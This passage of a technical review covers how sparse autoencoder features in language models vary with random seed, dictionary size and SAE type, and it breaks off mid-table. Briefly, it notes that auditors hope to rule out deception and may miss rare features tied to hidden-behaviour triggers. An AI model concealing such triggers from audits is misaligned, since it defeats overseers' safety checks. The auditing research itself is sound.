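# Instability of learned features across training seeds, dictionary sizes and model versions

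## What is a learned feature, and when do two features count as the same?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out how it produces its outputs. Most now study language models. They usually start by breaking a model's internal activity into smaller pieces, called features, in the hope that each piece stands for something a person can name, such as Arabic script, a percentage sign, or the name of a journal in a citation. Since 2023, a central tool for this has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activity of the first.

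The features that an SAE finds depend partly on choices unrelated to the model under study. If a researcher retrains the SAE from different random starting weights, or allows it more features, some of the features it finds will change. They can also change when the developer releases a new version of the model. How many stay the same matters to anyone who uses them to infer what a model represents, and especially to anyone who uses them to argue that a model is safe.

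### Activations and neurons

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. The vector that passes from layer to layer is called the residual stream, and each layer reads from it and adds its own output to it. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many of this field's experiments, this vector has 768 entries. Researchers also study activations inside the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. The individual units of the MLP are called neurons.

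Reading an MLP activation neuron by neuron mostly fails. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. This mixing is called polysemanticity. An auditor would learn very little from seeing that neuron fire.

The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in tiny networks trained on synthetic features. Each network had to compress a list of features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct the list. With five features and two dimensions, and with all five features present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rare,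 it stored more than two, so their directions could no longer all be perpendicular. In a slightly larger network, the extra features first appeared in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions, then in other geometric arrangements as their number grew. Features stored this way interfere with each other when they occur together, but rare features seldom occur together, so the interference does little harm. A space of several hundred dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. Each of these directions involves many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many directions.

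Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons, because a neuron can be polysemantic without it. Bricken and colleagues consider one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features A, B, C and D that never occur together and are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Partly for this reason, the group stopped trying to build models whose neurons each respond to one feature and turned to decomposing ordinary models after training.

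### The sparse autoencoder

If features are directions, an activation should be close to a weighted sum of a few of them, and the task is to find those directions. The method in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) is to sample activations from one place in the language model, train a sparse autoencoder on them, and interpret the features it learns.

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ with $n$ entries into $m$ numbers, where $m$ is usually much larger than $n$, and the decoder turns those numbers back into an approximation of $x$:

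$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Each of the $m$ units is a latent. The encoder vector of latent $i$ is row $i$ of $W_{enc}$, which governs when the latent fires. Its decoder direction is column $i$ of $W_{dec}$, which the latent adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its value $f_i(x)$. The function $\sigma$ makes every value nonnegative and most of them zero. The $m$ decoder directions make up the dictionary.

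Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the loss that training minimises in a general form. Some designs add an auxiliary term to it, which revives latents that have stopped firing:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second grows as the code becomes less sparse, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much error the researcher will accept in exchange for sparsity. With more directions than dimensions, there are endless ways to write the same activation as a weighted sum, and the sparsity term is almost the only thing that favours one over another. Neither term depends on what a latent means or on what later layers do with the activation. Researchers discovered only after training that many latents are readable.

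The natural measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on a token. Training cannot penalise L0 directly because a count changes in whole-number steps, which leaves gradient descent no slope to follow. An L1 SAE instead uses ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and penalises the sum of the latents' values. This penalty also shrinks the values of latents that should be strong, which makes the reconstruction worse. Training could also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every latent's value and doubling the length of its decoder direction. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of every decoder direction at one.

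A TopK SAE doesn't need an L1 penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the sparsity directly. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents, whether it is a comma or a word in a dense legal argument. BatchTopK SAEs relax this by sharing the budget across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate firing threshold for each latent. The type of SAE matters here because L1 and TopK SAEs differ a good deal in how much their features depend on the seed.

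The researcher also has to choose the dictionary size $m$. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and Leask and colleagues used 768 to 98,304 latents on GPT-2 Small. The loss does not indicate which size is right for understanding the model.

### Latents, features and the hope of a complete list

A latent is a component of an SAE, and a feature is a concept or property that someone takes the latent to represent. Paulo and Belrose (2026) insist on this distinction in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* because each latent belongs to only one SAE, but latents in different SAEs may well represent the same feature.

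Researchers infer what a latent represents by looking at passages on which it fires and guessing what they have in common, or they have a language model guess. Paulo and Belrose's pipeline gives 40 examples of a latent's activity to Llama 3.1 70B, which writes a short explanation. The model then receives the explanation with a set of passages and has to pick out those on which the latent fires. Its accuracy is the explanation's score. A good score means that the explanation predicts when the latent fires, but it isn't evidence that a second SAE would contain the same feature, or even that the language model has learned anything. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and some of the latents still earned high scores.

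Elhage and colleagues wanted more than labels for individual latents. They wanted grounds for confidence that a model would never deliberately deceive people, and they thought the ability to "identify and enumerate over all features" was a promising way to get them. With a complete list, a researcher could make statements about every part of the computation, including dangers that nobody had thought to look for. A model that represents the world has to represent deception too, so they did not expect to prove that a deception feature was absent. They hoped for something closer to a proof that all features of this kind are absent from certain circuits, which are groups of connected features that carry out a computation together. Such a proof would cover only the features on the list.

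Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of features which dictionary learning would return if the dictionary could be unlimited in size, and that smaller dictionaries give coarser versions of this set. They were agnostic about whether a model is in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique (there are no alternative versions of it), complete (it leaves out no feature) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). These properties can fail separately. A dictionary might be incomplete because it is missing a feature, or it might not be atomic because it has one latent for "blue square" instead of separate latents for "blue" and "square".

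A test of the hope can vary three things, which bear on different parts of it. Changing only the seed, the number that fixes the SAE's random starting weights, tests uniqueness most directly. Everything else must stay the same, so Paulo and Belrose train their SAEs on the same data in the same order. Changing the dictionary size tests completeness and atomicity, since a larger dictionary may contain features that a smaller one lacked, or split the old ones into pieces. Changing the language model, either to an unrelated one or to a later version of the same model, tests universality, the claim that separately trained models learn the same features. This is a further claim, because a model could have exactly one correct list of features and share few of them with other models.

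Researchers can easily hold the seed fixed by accident. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. They think the close matches other researchers reported between SAEs on adjacent Gemma 2 layers probably depend on the shared seed.

### Pairing the latents of two dictionaries

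Comparing the first latent of one SAE with the first latent of another is useless, because latents have no fixed order. Anyone can shuffle the rows of an encoder, shuffle the columns of its decoder in the same way, and end up with an SAE that computes exactly the same function from weights that look quite different. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, state the ideal that survives the shuffling: two dictionaries are equivalent when each direction in one is a rescaled copy of its own partner in the other. Separately trained dictionaries rarely come that close, so researchers use a graded measure, the cosine similarity of two directions:

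$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

It equals 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite, and it ignores length.

Nearest-neighbour matching gives each latent in dictionary A the latent in dictionary B with the highest cosine. The average of these best cosines is the mean maximum cosine similarity, or MMCS:

$$\text{MMCS}(A \to B) = \frac{1}{m_A}\sum_i \max_j \cos(a_i, b_j)$$

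where $m_A$ is the number of latents in A. The measure is cheap and works for dictionaries of different sizes. Its flaw is that several latents in A can claim the same partner in B.

One-to-one matching prevents this because each latent in B can be matched only once. The best pairing is the one with the largest total cosine. Checking every possible pairing is infeasible with thousands of latents, but the standard Hungarian algorithm finds the best one efficiently.

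A small example shows how the two rules come apart. Take three latents in each dictionary, with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.30 |

Under nearest-neighbour matching, A1 matches B1, and A2 and A3 both match B2. The cosines are 0.95, 0.80 and 0.78, so the mean is 0.84 and all three matches are above 0.7. Under one-to-one matching, only one of A2 and A3 can match B2. Pairing A2 with B2 and A3 with B3 gives a total of 0.80 + 0.30 = 1.10, while pairing A3 with B2 and A2 with B3 gives 0.78 + 0.20 = 0.98. One-to-one matching therefore uses the first arrangement, which lowers the mean over all three pairs to 0.68 and leaves only two matches above 0.7.

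Neither answer is wrong. A2 and A3 may be narrower versions of B2, in which case B does contain a close match for every feature in A. But B3 has no counterpart in A, and matching each feature in A to its nearest neighbour in B leaves it out. Starting from B, the best cosines are 0.95, 0.80 and 0.30, with a mean of 0.68, so MMCS depends on which dictionary the matching starts from.

For two dictionaries of the same size, the two matching rules give similar results in practice. Paulo and Belrose found that the Hungarian algorithm matches most latents to their nearest neighbour, and that the fraction of shared features hardly changes when they switch rules. Gerasimov and colleagues also compared the two rules and found that the matched sets had an overlap of 0.978 (intersection over union). The choice of matching algorithm is therefore unlikely to explain why two SAEs of the same size disagree.

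### Thresholds, means and shares

Counting shared features from cosine similarities requires a cut-off, usually 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Random directions in a plane would often be that close, but a cosine of 0.7 is far above what chance would produce in a high-dimensional space. In 768 dimensions, the cosines of random directions scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.036, and even the best of 16,384 random candidates would typically reach only about 0.14. Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 still differ considerably, because only about half of one's squared length (0.7² = 0.49) lies along the other.

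The 0.7 threshold has some empirical basis, but only for particular SAEs. Leask and colleagues added latents one at a time from a larger GPT-2 dictionary to a smaller one. Latents whose highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, which suggests that they added new information. Those above 0.7 tended to duplicate existing latents and make the reconstruction worse. For the Gemma Scope SAEs, the same group chose 0.4. Gerasimov and colleagues adopted 0.7 and then varied it. Stricter thresholds left fewer stable features in every type of SAE they tried, but didn't change how the types ranked. Comparisons between SAEs under the same matching rule are therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage of stable features.

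Some researchers report an average instead of a count. Song and colleagues propose the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC, which is the mean absolute cosine under the best one-to-one matching. For two dictionaries $A$ and $A'$ with $m$ latents each,

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,A') = \frac{1}{m}\,\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|\langle a_i, a'_j\rangle|}{\|a_i\|\,\|a'_j\|}$$

where $M$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. The absolute value comes from an older field, independent component analysis, in which the sign of a component is arbitrary. It fits SAEs a little awkwardly, since a latent that can only add its direction does a different job from a latent that adds the opposite one.

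On one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, Song and colleagues report a PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs. This is the mean cosine across matched pairs, and the same mean can come from very different shares of matching features. Under the 0.7 rule, all of the features would count as shared if every pair had a cosine of exactly 0.80, but only a third would if a third of the pairs were perfect copies and the rest were just below 0.7. Song and colleagues break down 16,383 matched pairs, of which 13,640 (83%) have cosines above 0.58 and 1,320 have cosines below 0.34. The top band runs from 0.58 to 1.00, so it includes pairs on both sides of the 0.7 threshold. Paulo and Belrose's figure of 30% for Llama 3 8B is a share, so comparing it with a mean of 0.80 requires knowing how the cosines are distributed.

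Means and shares describe whole dictionaries. An auditor is more likely to care about one latent, and to want to know whether it would turn up again. Gerasimov and colleagues define its reappearance probability as the chance that a newly trained dictionary contains a close counterpart. To estimate it they train $N+1$ SAEs that differ only in their seed, pick one as the anchor, and count the other runs in which the latent finds a match:

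$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(e_i^{(0)}, e_j^{(k)}\right) \ge \theta\right\}$$

Here $e_i^{(0)}$ is the latent's decoder direction in the anchor, $e_j^{(k)}$ is a direction in run $k$, and $\theta$ is the threshold, normally 0.7. Their main experiment uses $N = 95$ runs. They call a feature stable if the estimate is at least 0.95 (a match in 91 or more runs) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (a match in four or fewer). The standard error is then at most about 0.05. With only one run besides the anchor, the estimate can only be 0 or 1, so comparing two SAEs gives almost no information about how reliable any particular latent is. The method therefore needs dozens of training runs, which is feasible for GPT-2 but much less so for a large model.

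### What a cosine can miss

Each latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, and a matching rule must specify which to compare. Most of this work compares only decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose match the encoders and decoders separately, and they count a feature as shared only if it has the same partner in both matchings and both cosines are at least 0.7. The average cosine was 0.72 where the two matchings agreed and 0.33 where they disagreed. Their rule is stricter than a decoder-only rule, so it should give a somewhat lower share of shared features for the same dictionaries.

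There is decent evidence that decoder cosine tracks what people mean by "the same feature", at least within one language model. Leask and colleagues compared it with how similarly latents fire, using two GPT-2 dictionaries of different sizes. Above a cosine of 0.5, one measure explained 87% of the variance in the other. Song and colleagues had a language model rate, from 1 to 10, how alike the automatic explanations of matched latents were. The average rating rose from 1.7 in the lowest cosine band to 8.3 in the highest. However, the model rated only 20 pairs per band, and the top band is too wide to show whether a cosine of 0.6 differs from one of 0.95. Cosine can also mislead, because a component shared by every decoder direction would raise all the cosines regardless of what the latents represented.

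The decoder cosine is meaningless between two separately trained models, because their activation spaces have no axes in common. Bricken and colleagues therefore run both models on the same text and correlate the latents' values, which they call activation similarity. They also compare logit weights, the amounts by which a feature raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token. The two measures can disagree, as they do for a pair of features that fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations. The features' activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights are negatively correlated. Both features strongly raise a single token, the full stop that comes next, and they differ only on tokens that were implausible anyway. When the group weighted each feature's effect by the token that actually followed, the two kinds of similarity largely agreed, and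 they kept activation correlation as their measure across models.

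## How many features come back when only the random seed changes?

By most estimates, training a TopK SAE on a small language model again with a different random seed recovers between 40% and 75% of the first run's features. Some published figures are far lower, and some for L1 SAEs are above 90%. Much of this variation comes from how researchers train the SAEs and count matches, so a percentage is hard to interpret without those details.

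### From two runs to nine

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, giving each SAE the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Two of these SAEs shared 42% of their features under the strict rule, which requires a match in both the encoder and the decoder. The cosine similarities formed a high cluster and a low cluster. Pairs in the high cluster tended to fire in similar contexts and pairs in the low cluster were mostly unrelated, so most latents without a partner are not close variants of a latent in the other SAE.

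On Llama 3 8B, the largest model Paulo and Belrose tried, 30% of features came back. This may reflect the size of the model, the size of its dictionary, or both, and the comparison with Llama can't separate the two effects. The Llama dictionary was four times larger, with 131,072 latents, because they kept the ratio of latents to input dimensions the same across models. On Pythia-160M alone, larger dictionaries overlapped less across seeds.

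An earlier blog post from EleutherAI, where Paulo and Belrose work, reported 53% for what looks like the same experiment. The layer, dictionary size, amount of training and even the average cosines are the same, and neither text explains the change. An eleven-point difference within one group is a good reason not to rely on the exact percentage.

A latent with no counterpart in a second run might still turn up in a third, so Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia and compared all 36 pairs. About 35% of the latents in any one of the nine SAEs still had no counterpart in the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of a match in each new run, only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, would remain unmatched after eight comparisons. The latents must therefore differ greatly, with some returning nearly every time and a large group hardly ever returning. The unmatched share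 was still falling slowly at nine runs. A curve that levels off above zero fitted it significantly better than one that falls to zero, though nine runs are not many to extrapolate from.

### Ninety-six runs

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with different seeds on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, enough to measure how stable each latent was. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and k = 64, and was trained on the same billion tokens in the same order. About 52% of the latents were stable by the paper's 95% cut-off, about 10% were unstable, and the remaining 38% fell in between.

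The mean reappearance probability was about 0.75, so two runs would be expected to share about 75% of their features. This is the figure to compare with Paulo and Belrose's 42%.

Several things could account for the gap. The GPT-2 dictionaries had half as many latents, they came from a different model and a different part of the layer, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoders. The matching rule can make a large difference. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained small L1 SAEs on images of handwritten digits and counted matches under both rules. With one common training recipe, 48% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7 in another seed, but only 1.7% passed Paulo and Belrose's strict rule. They also found a large difference on language model activations from Pythia-70M, where just under 10% of latents passed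 the decoder test and under 2% passed the strict one.

### Training time, sparsity and dictionary size

Longer training makes SAEs agree more, up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their GPT-2 SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell early and then levelled off near 8%, while the stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a steeper rise on Pythia-70M with three seeds. After excluding latents that matched in only one of the two other runs, they found that 15% of the rest matched in both after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. A short training run can therefore make features look much less reproducible than a longer one would, but the plateau on GPT-2 suggests that longer training alone will not remove the last unstable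 latents.

Allowing more active latents has the opposite effect. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all found less agreement between seeds as k rose. On GPT-2, the stable share fell from 62% at k = 32 to 50% at k = 80, and the unstable share rose from 5% to 12%. On Pythia-70M, 64% of latents were stable across the three seeds at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and only 3% at k = 256. Part of the drop at k = 256 came from latents that had nearly stopped firing, since only 21% of the dictionary was still in regular use. But even among the latents in use, only about 16% were stable. Explained variance improves as k rises, so choosing k by reconstruction alone favours less reproducible features.

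The evidence on dictionary size is less consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell steadily as they added latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found no single pattern when they increased the number of latents from 16,384 to 65,536. The unstable share fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. It also varied with depth. With 16,384 latents, the unstable share in GPT-2 fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10, and Gemma 2 2B showed a similar decline from a lower start. Small differences in these figures deserve little weight, because layer 7 of GPT-2 was 45% stable and 8% unstable in the same survey of models, but 52% and 10% in the main comparison.

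### Which latents fail to come back?

Paulo and Belrose found that latents shared by more seeds had better explanations on average, but many latents confined to one seed also had good explanations. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words. Another latent fired on definite articles and similar words in formal legal language, with an explanation score of 0.91 and a best partner at 0.27. These examples show that someone who trains a single SAE can miss features that another seed would have found and that have clear explanations. Paulo and Belrose chose the examples for their contrast, so they do not show how common such latents are.

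On GPT-2, the unstable latents were more often about spelling. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model explain the latents and then counted words in the better explanations. "Substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%. Typical unstable latents fired on words beginning with "Tro" or "wr", and typical stable ones fired on reflexive pronouns or on expressions of purpose such as "so as to". GPT-5 sorted 100 explanations into stable and unstable with 88% accuracy after seeing 100 labelled examples and no other information about the latents.

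Latents that fire more often also tend to be more stable across seeds. Song and colleagues grouped the matched latents of two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M by how often they fired. The average cosine similarity rose from 0.51 in the rarest group, with at most 2.4 activations per million tokens, to 0.96 in the most frequent. In Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs, stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. But Paulo and Belrose found a significant number of unmatched latents that fired more often than latents present in all nine of their SAEs.

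Lim and colleagues measured how well a latent's frequency predicts its stability. Their score is the chance of ranking a random stable latent above a random unstable one, so guessing scores 0.5. Frequency alone scored 0.61. A latent's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, which they call neighbour crowding, scored 0.82, and six such statistics together scored 0.87. Crowded latents came back more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

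Crowding might have produced false matches, since a latent in a dense region is more likely to have some direction nearby in the other dictionary. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing when the matched latents fired. The median correlation between matched latents' activations was 0.90, against at most 0.03 for the second-best match, so most of the matches look genuine. The six statistics are practical because they all come from one training run. A predictor fitted on Pythia-70M also worked almost as well on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M as one fitted on those models' own labels. It did worse on GPT-2, where it worked only after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to fit that model.

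### Do the unstable latents matter to the model?

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by masking latents, which means setting their values to zero and rebuilding the activation from the rest. Unstable latents fire less often, so they masked four of them for every stable one to make the comparison fairer. They measured the loss of explained variance, then put the reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Masking the stable latents did far more damage on both measures. Masking even a large number of unstable latents changed the next-token loss only modestly.

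Both measures are averages over ordinary text, so a latent that fires on one token in a hundred thousand barely affects them, however much it matters on that token. Some of the features an auditor most wants to find, such as one for a phrase that triggers hidden behaviour, could be this rare. The masking test is good evidence that stable latents carry most of what an SAE captures about everyday text, but much weaker evidence that an auditor can ignore the unstable ones.

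Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents, as a group, occupy much the same region of activation space in every run, even though their individual directions differ, so they are not simply noise.

### A control on an untrained model

Gerasimov and colleagues credit *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) with showing that explanations can score well on a random model. They found the same in their own control on an untrained GPT-2, where they also tested stability. On the untrained model, the stable share of latents collapsed and unstable latents dominated, whereas on the trained GPT-2 a large share remained stable across a wide range of cosine thresholds.

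Latents from an untrained network can get high explanation scores because the network's activations still depend on the input tokens. A latent can respond to a handful of similar tokens, which makes it easy to describe. The description is then accurate about the text but doesn't show anything the model has learned. Retraining from other seeds revealed a difference that the explanation scores could not reliably detect.

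Comparing seeds works best as a check on a whole dictionary. A single latent's reappearance is weaker evidence, because the dictionaries trained from every seed could learn the same regularity in the text even if the model doesn't use it.

### L1 against TopK

Researchers disagree about which type of SAE is more reproducible. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity. They also cite two earlier studies of GPT-2 that found over 90% of latents shared between seeds, with ReLU SAEs and smaller dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same ordering. These are some of their results for layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents:

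| SAE type | Active latents (L0) | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With a little over 60 active latents, the L1 SAE is much more stable than the TopK SAE, but it reconstructs the activations less well. A fairer comparison is between SAEs with similar explained variance, such as the L1 SAE with 91 active latents and the TopK SAE with 32. Of the L1 SAE's latents, 76% are stable, compared with 62% for TopK, but the L1 SAE has nearly three times as many active latents. Also at similar explained variance, JumpReLU has about a third as many unstable latents as TopK when its explained variance is 0.902.

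Song and colleagues found the reverse, with TopK SAEs more consistent than standard L1 SAEs. On Pythia-160M, their TopK SAEs reached a PW-MCC of 0.82 and their standard SAEs 0.47. On Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 0.79 and 0.57. They argue that the right architecture can achieve high consistency, and they support their ranking with a theorem about when sparse codes are unique. They also describe the 30% overlap in the earlier literature as a result for standard SAEs, but Paulo and Belrose measured it on TopK SAEs. If that result is relevant to the ranking, it is evidence against it.

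Dead latents, which have stopped firing, probably explain part of the conflict. PW-MCC averages over the whole dictionary, and a dead latent that stays near its random starting direction will have a best cosine of only about 0.14. Song and colleagues note that their L1 SAEs had more latents in the lowest frequency range than their TopK SAEs, and that these lowered the average. If the working latents of the L1 SAE had matched as well as those of the TopK SAE, at 0.82, roughly half the dictionary would have to be dead to bring the average down to 0.47, which is a lot but not impossible for an L1 SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues' L1 SAEs can hardly have had this problem, since latents stuck near random directions would have counted as unstable, and only 0.3% were unstable.

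The choice of settings also helped TopK. Song and colleagues tried several sparsity levels for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. For TopK on Pythia-160M this was k = 20, the sparsest setting they tried, and the other groups also found TopK SAEs most reproducible at low k. For L1 it was the strongest penalty they tried, so a stronger one might have scored higher. The comparison therefore uses the most consistent setting tried for each type, without holding sparsity or reconstruction equal.

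Scores also depend on the language model. Song and colleagues' JumpReLU SAEs scored 0.49 on Pythia-160M and 0.74 on Gemma 2 2B, a larger gap than many of those between SAE types on either model. Paulo and Belrose compared L1 with TopK only on GPT-2, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, so some of the disagreement could come from a real difference between GPT-2 and the other models.

An L1 SAE with few dead latents is probably more reproducible than a TopK SAE with the same number of active latents. Two groups found this on GPT-2 using different matching rules, and both accounted for sparsity. Song and colleagues' low scores are better evidence that L1 training can leave much of a dictionary dead than that its working latents are arbitrary. Computing both measures on the same SAEs, with and without the dead latents, would largely settle the question.

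The difference in measure seems to explain only part of the gap between Song and colleagues' 0.82 and Paulo and Belrose's 42%. Both figures describe TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, but the first is a mean cosine and the second is a share of latents. The mean cosine in Paulo and Belrose's experiment was at most 0.72, the average for latents whose encoder and decoder matchings agreed. That average includes encoder cosines, so the comparison is rough, but their SAEs seem to have been less consistent than Song and colleagues'. They also had twice as many latents and were trained on an MLP instead of the residual stream.

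### The training recipe, the data and the Gemma Scope seed

The share of features that come back can differ widely between studies, even for the same type of SAE on the same layer. Lim and colleagues and Jedryszek and Crook both trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 3 of Pythia-70M, with three seeds each. At k = 64, Lim and colleagues found a decoder match in both other seeds for 64% of latents. Jedryszek and Crook found decoder matches for fewer than 10% at values of k from 40 to 320. Their dictionaries were twice as large, which seems too small a difference to produce this gap. Training length may be the cause, because few features were stable in Lim and colleagues' SAEs after 50 million tokens. A published overlap may not apply to a new TopK SAE, even one trained from a standard recipe, which is a reason to run a second seed before relying on it.

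Most of these figures also come from SAEs trained on the same data in the same order. This isolates the effect of the starting weights, but Lim and colleagues think it probably makes features easier to match across seeds. Two teams working independently would train on data in different orders, and possibly on different datasets.

Changing the dataset can affect the learned features more than changing the seed. In small tests on GPT-2, TopK SAEs trained on different text collections shared far fewer features than SAEs that differed only in their seed, and the overlap was smallest when one of the collections consisted of simple children's stories. The training objective would lead one to expect this, because a dictionary has a limited number of latents, and a pattern that is common in one collection and rare in another is worth a latent only in the first. The text may also affect how well SAEs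 trained with different seeds agree. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), who argue that outside text is partly unlike anything the language model would normally process, and report better agreement between seeds when they train SAEs on text the model itself generated.

A shared seed can inflate the match figures. Two SAEs of the same shape that start from the same seed begin with identical decoder directions. Latents that move little during training will therefore still match closely at the end, whether or not the two SAEs have learned the same feature. Gemma Scope's SAEs share a single seed, which casts doubt on the good matches that Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) reported between adjacent Gemma 2 layers.

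The objection applies to those matches between layers but does not show that Gemma 2's features are unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues, whose group includes Balagansky and Gavrilov, later trained their own SAEs on Gemma 2 2B from different seeds. Between 48% and 68% of the latents were stable, depending on the layer and dictionary size, and at most about 4% were unstable. The matches between layers need the same test, with a different seed for each layer.

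## What happens to features when the dictionary grows?

A larger dictionary adds new features, but it also lacks some that a smaller dictionary found. Narrower features or combinations take their place.

### The base64 feature and the chemical elements

Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes for the same one-layer model and found that one latent in a small dictionary could correspond to several in a larger one. They called this feature splitting. For example, the dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters and digits. That latent seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three base64 latents, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

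Together, the three latents covered the same text as the original one. The first fired mostly on letters and the second on digits. They predicted much the same next tokens, except that the digit latent predicted another digit much less strongly. Bricken and colleagues traced this to the tokeniser, which merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a token with a single digit is never followed by more digits. The third latent had no obvious pattern until they decoded the strings and found that it fired on base64 that encodes readable text. At least some of these distinctions therefore affect the model's predictions.

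Features also merge as the dictionary grows, so the splits do not form a tree. A small dictionary tends to have one latent for a token, such as "the", and another for a context, such as mathematical writing. A larger one has a latent for "the" in mathematical writing, which combines the two. One of the group's larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the", in different contexts.

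A larger dictionary can also add features that a smaller one lacks. Leask and colleagues cite SAEs for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, where a larger dictionary had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent. This suggests that a small dictionary leaves some things out, and is not only a coarse summary of a large one, as the base64 case suggests.

### Stitching two dictionaries together

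Leask and colleagues developed a method called SAE stitching to find out how much of each happens. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum over its active latents, so a researcher can add a term from another SAE trained on the same activations, or remove one, and measure the error again.

Leask and colleagues first insert one latent from the larger SAE into the smaller one. They call it a novel latent if reconstruction improves, and a reconstruction latent if reconstruction gets worse because the stitched SAE now adds the same information twice. Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so in practice they count a latent as novel if its highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller SAE is below a threshold (0.7 for GPT-2, 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B).

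A reconstruction latent has to replace latents in the smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues link latents across the two SAEs when their cosine similarity is above the threshold, then swap each connected group as a whole. A swap might replace one broad latent with two narrower ones. Adding the novel latents and swapping all the groups turns the smaller SAE into the larger one step by step.

They trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, each twice the size of the one before and all with the same sparsity penalty:

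| Dictionary size | Active latents (L0) | Mean squared error |
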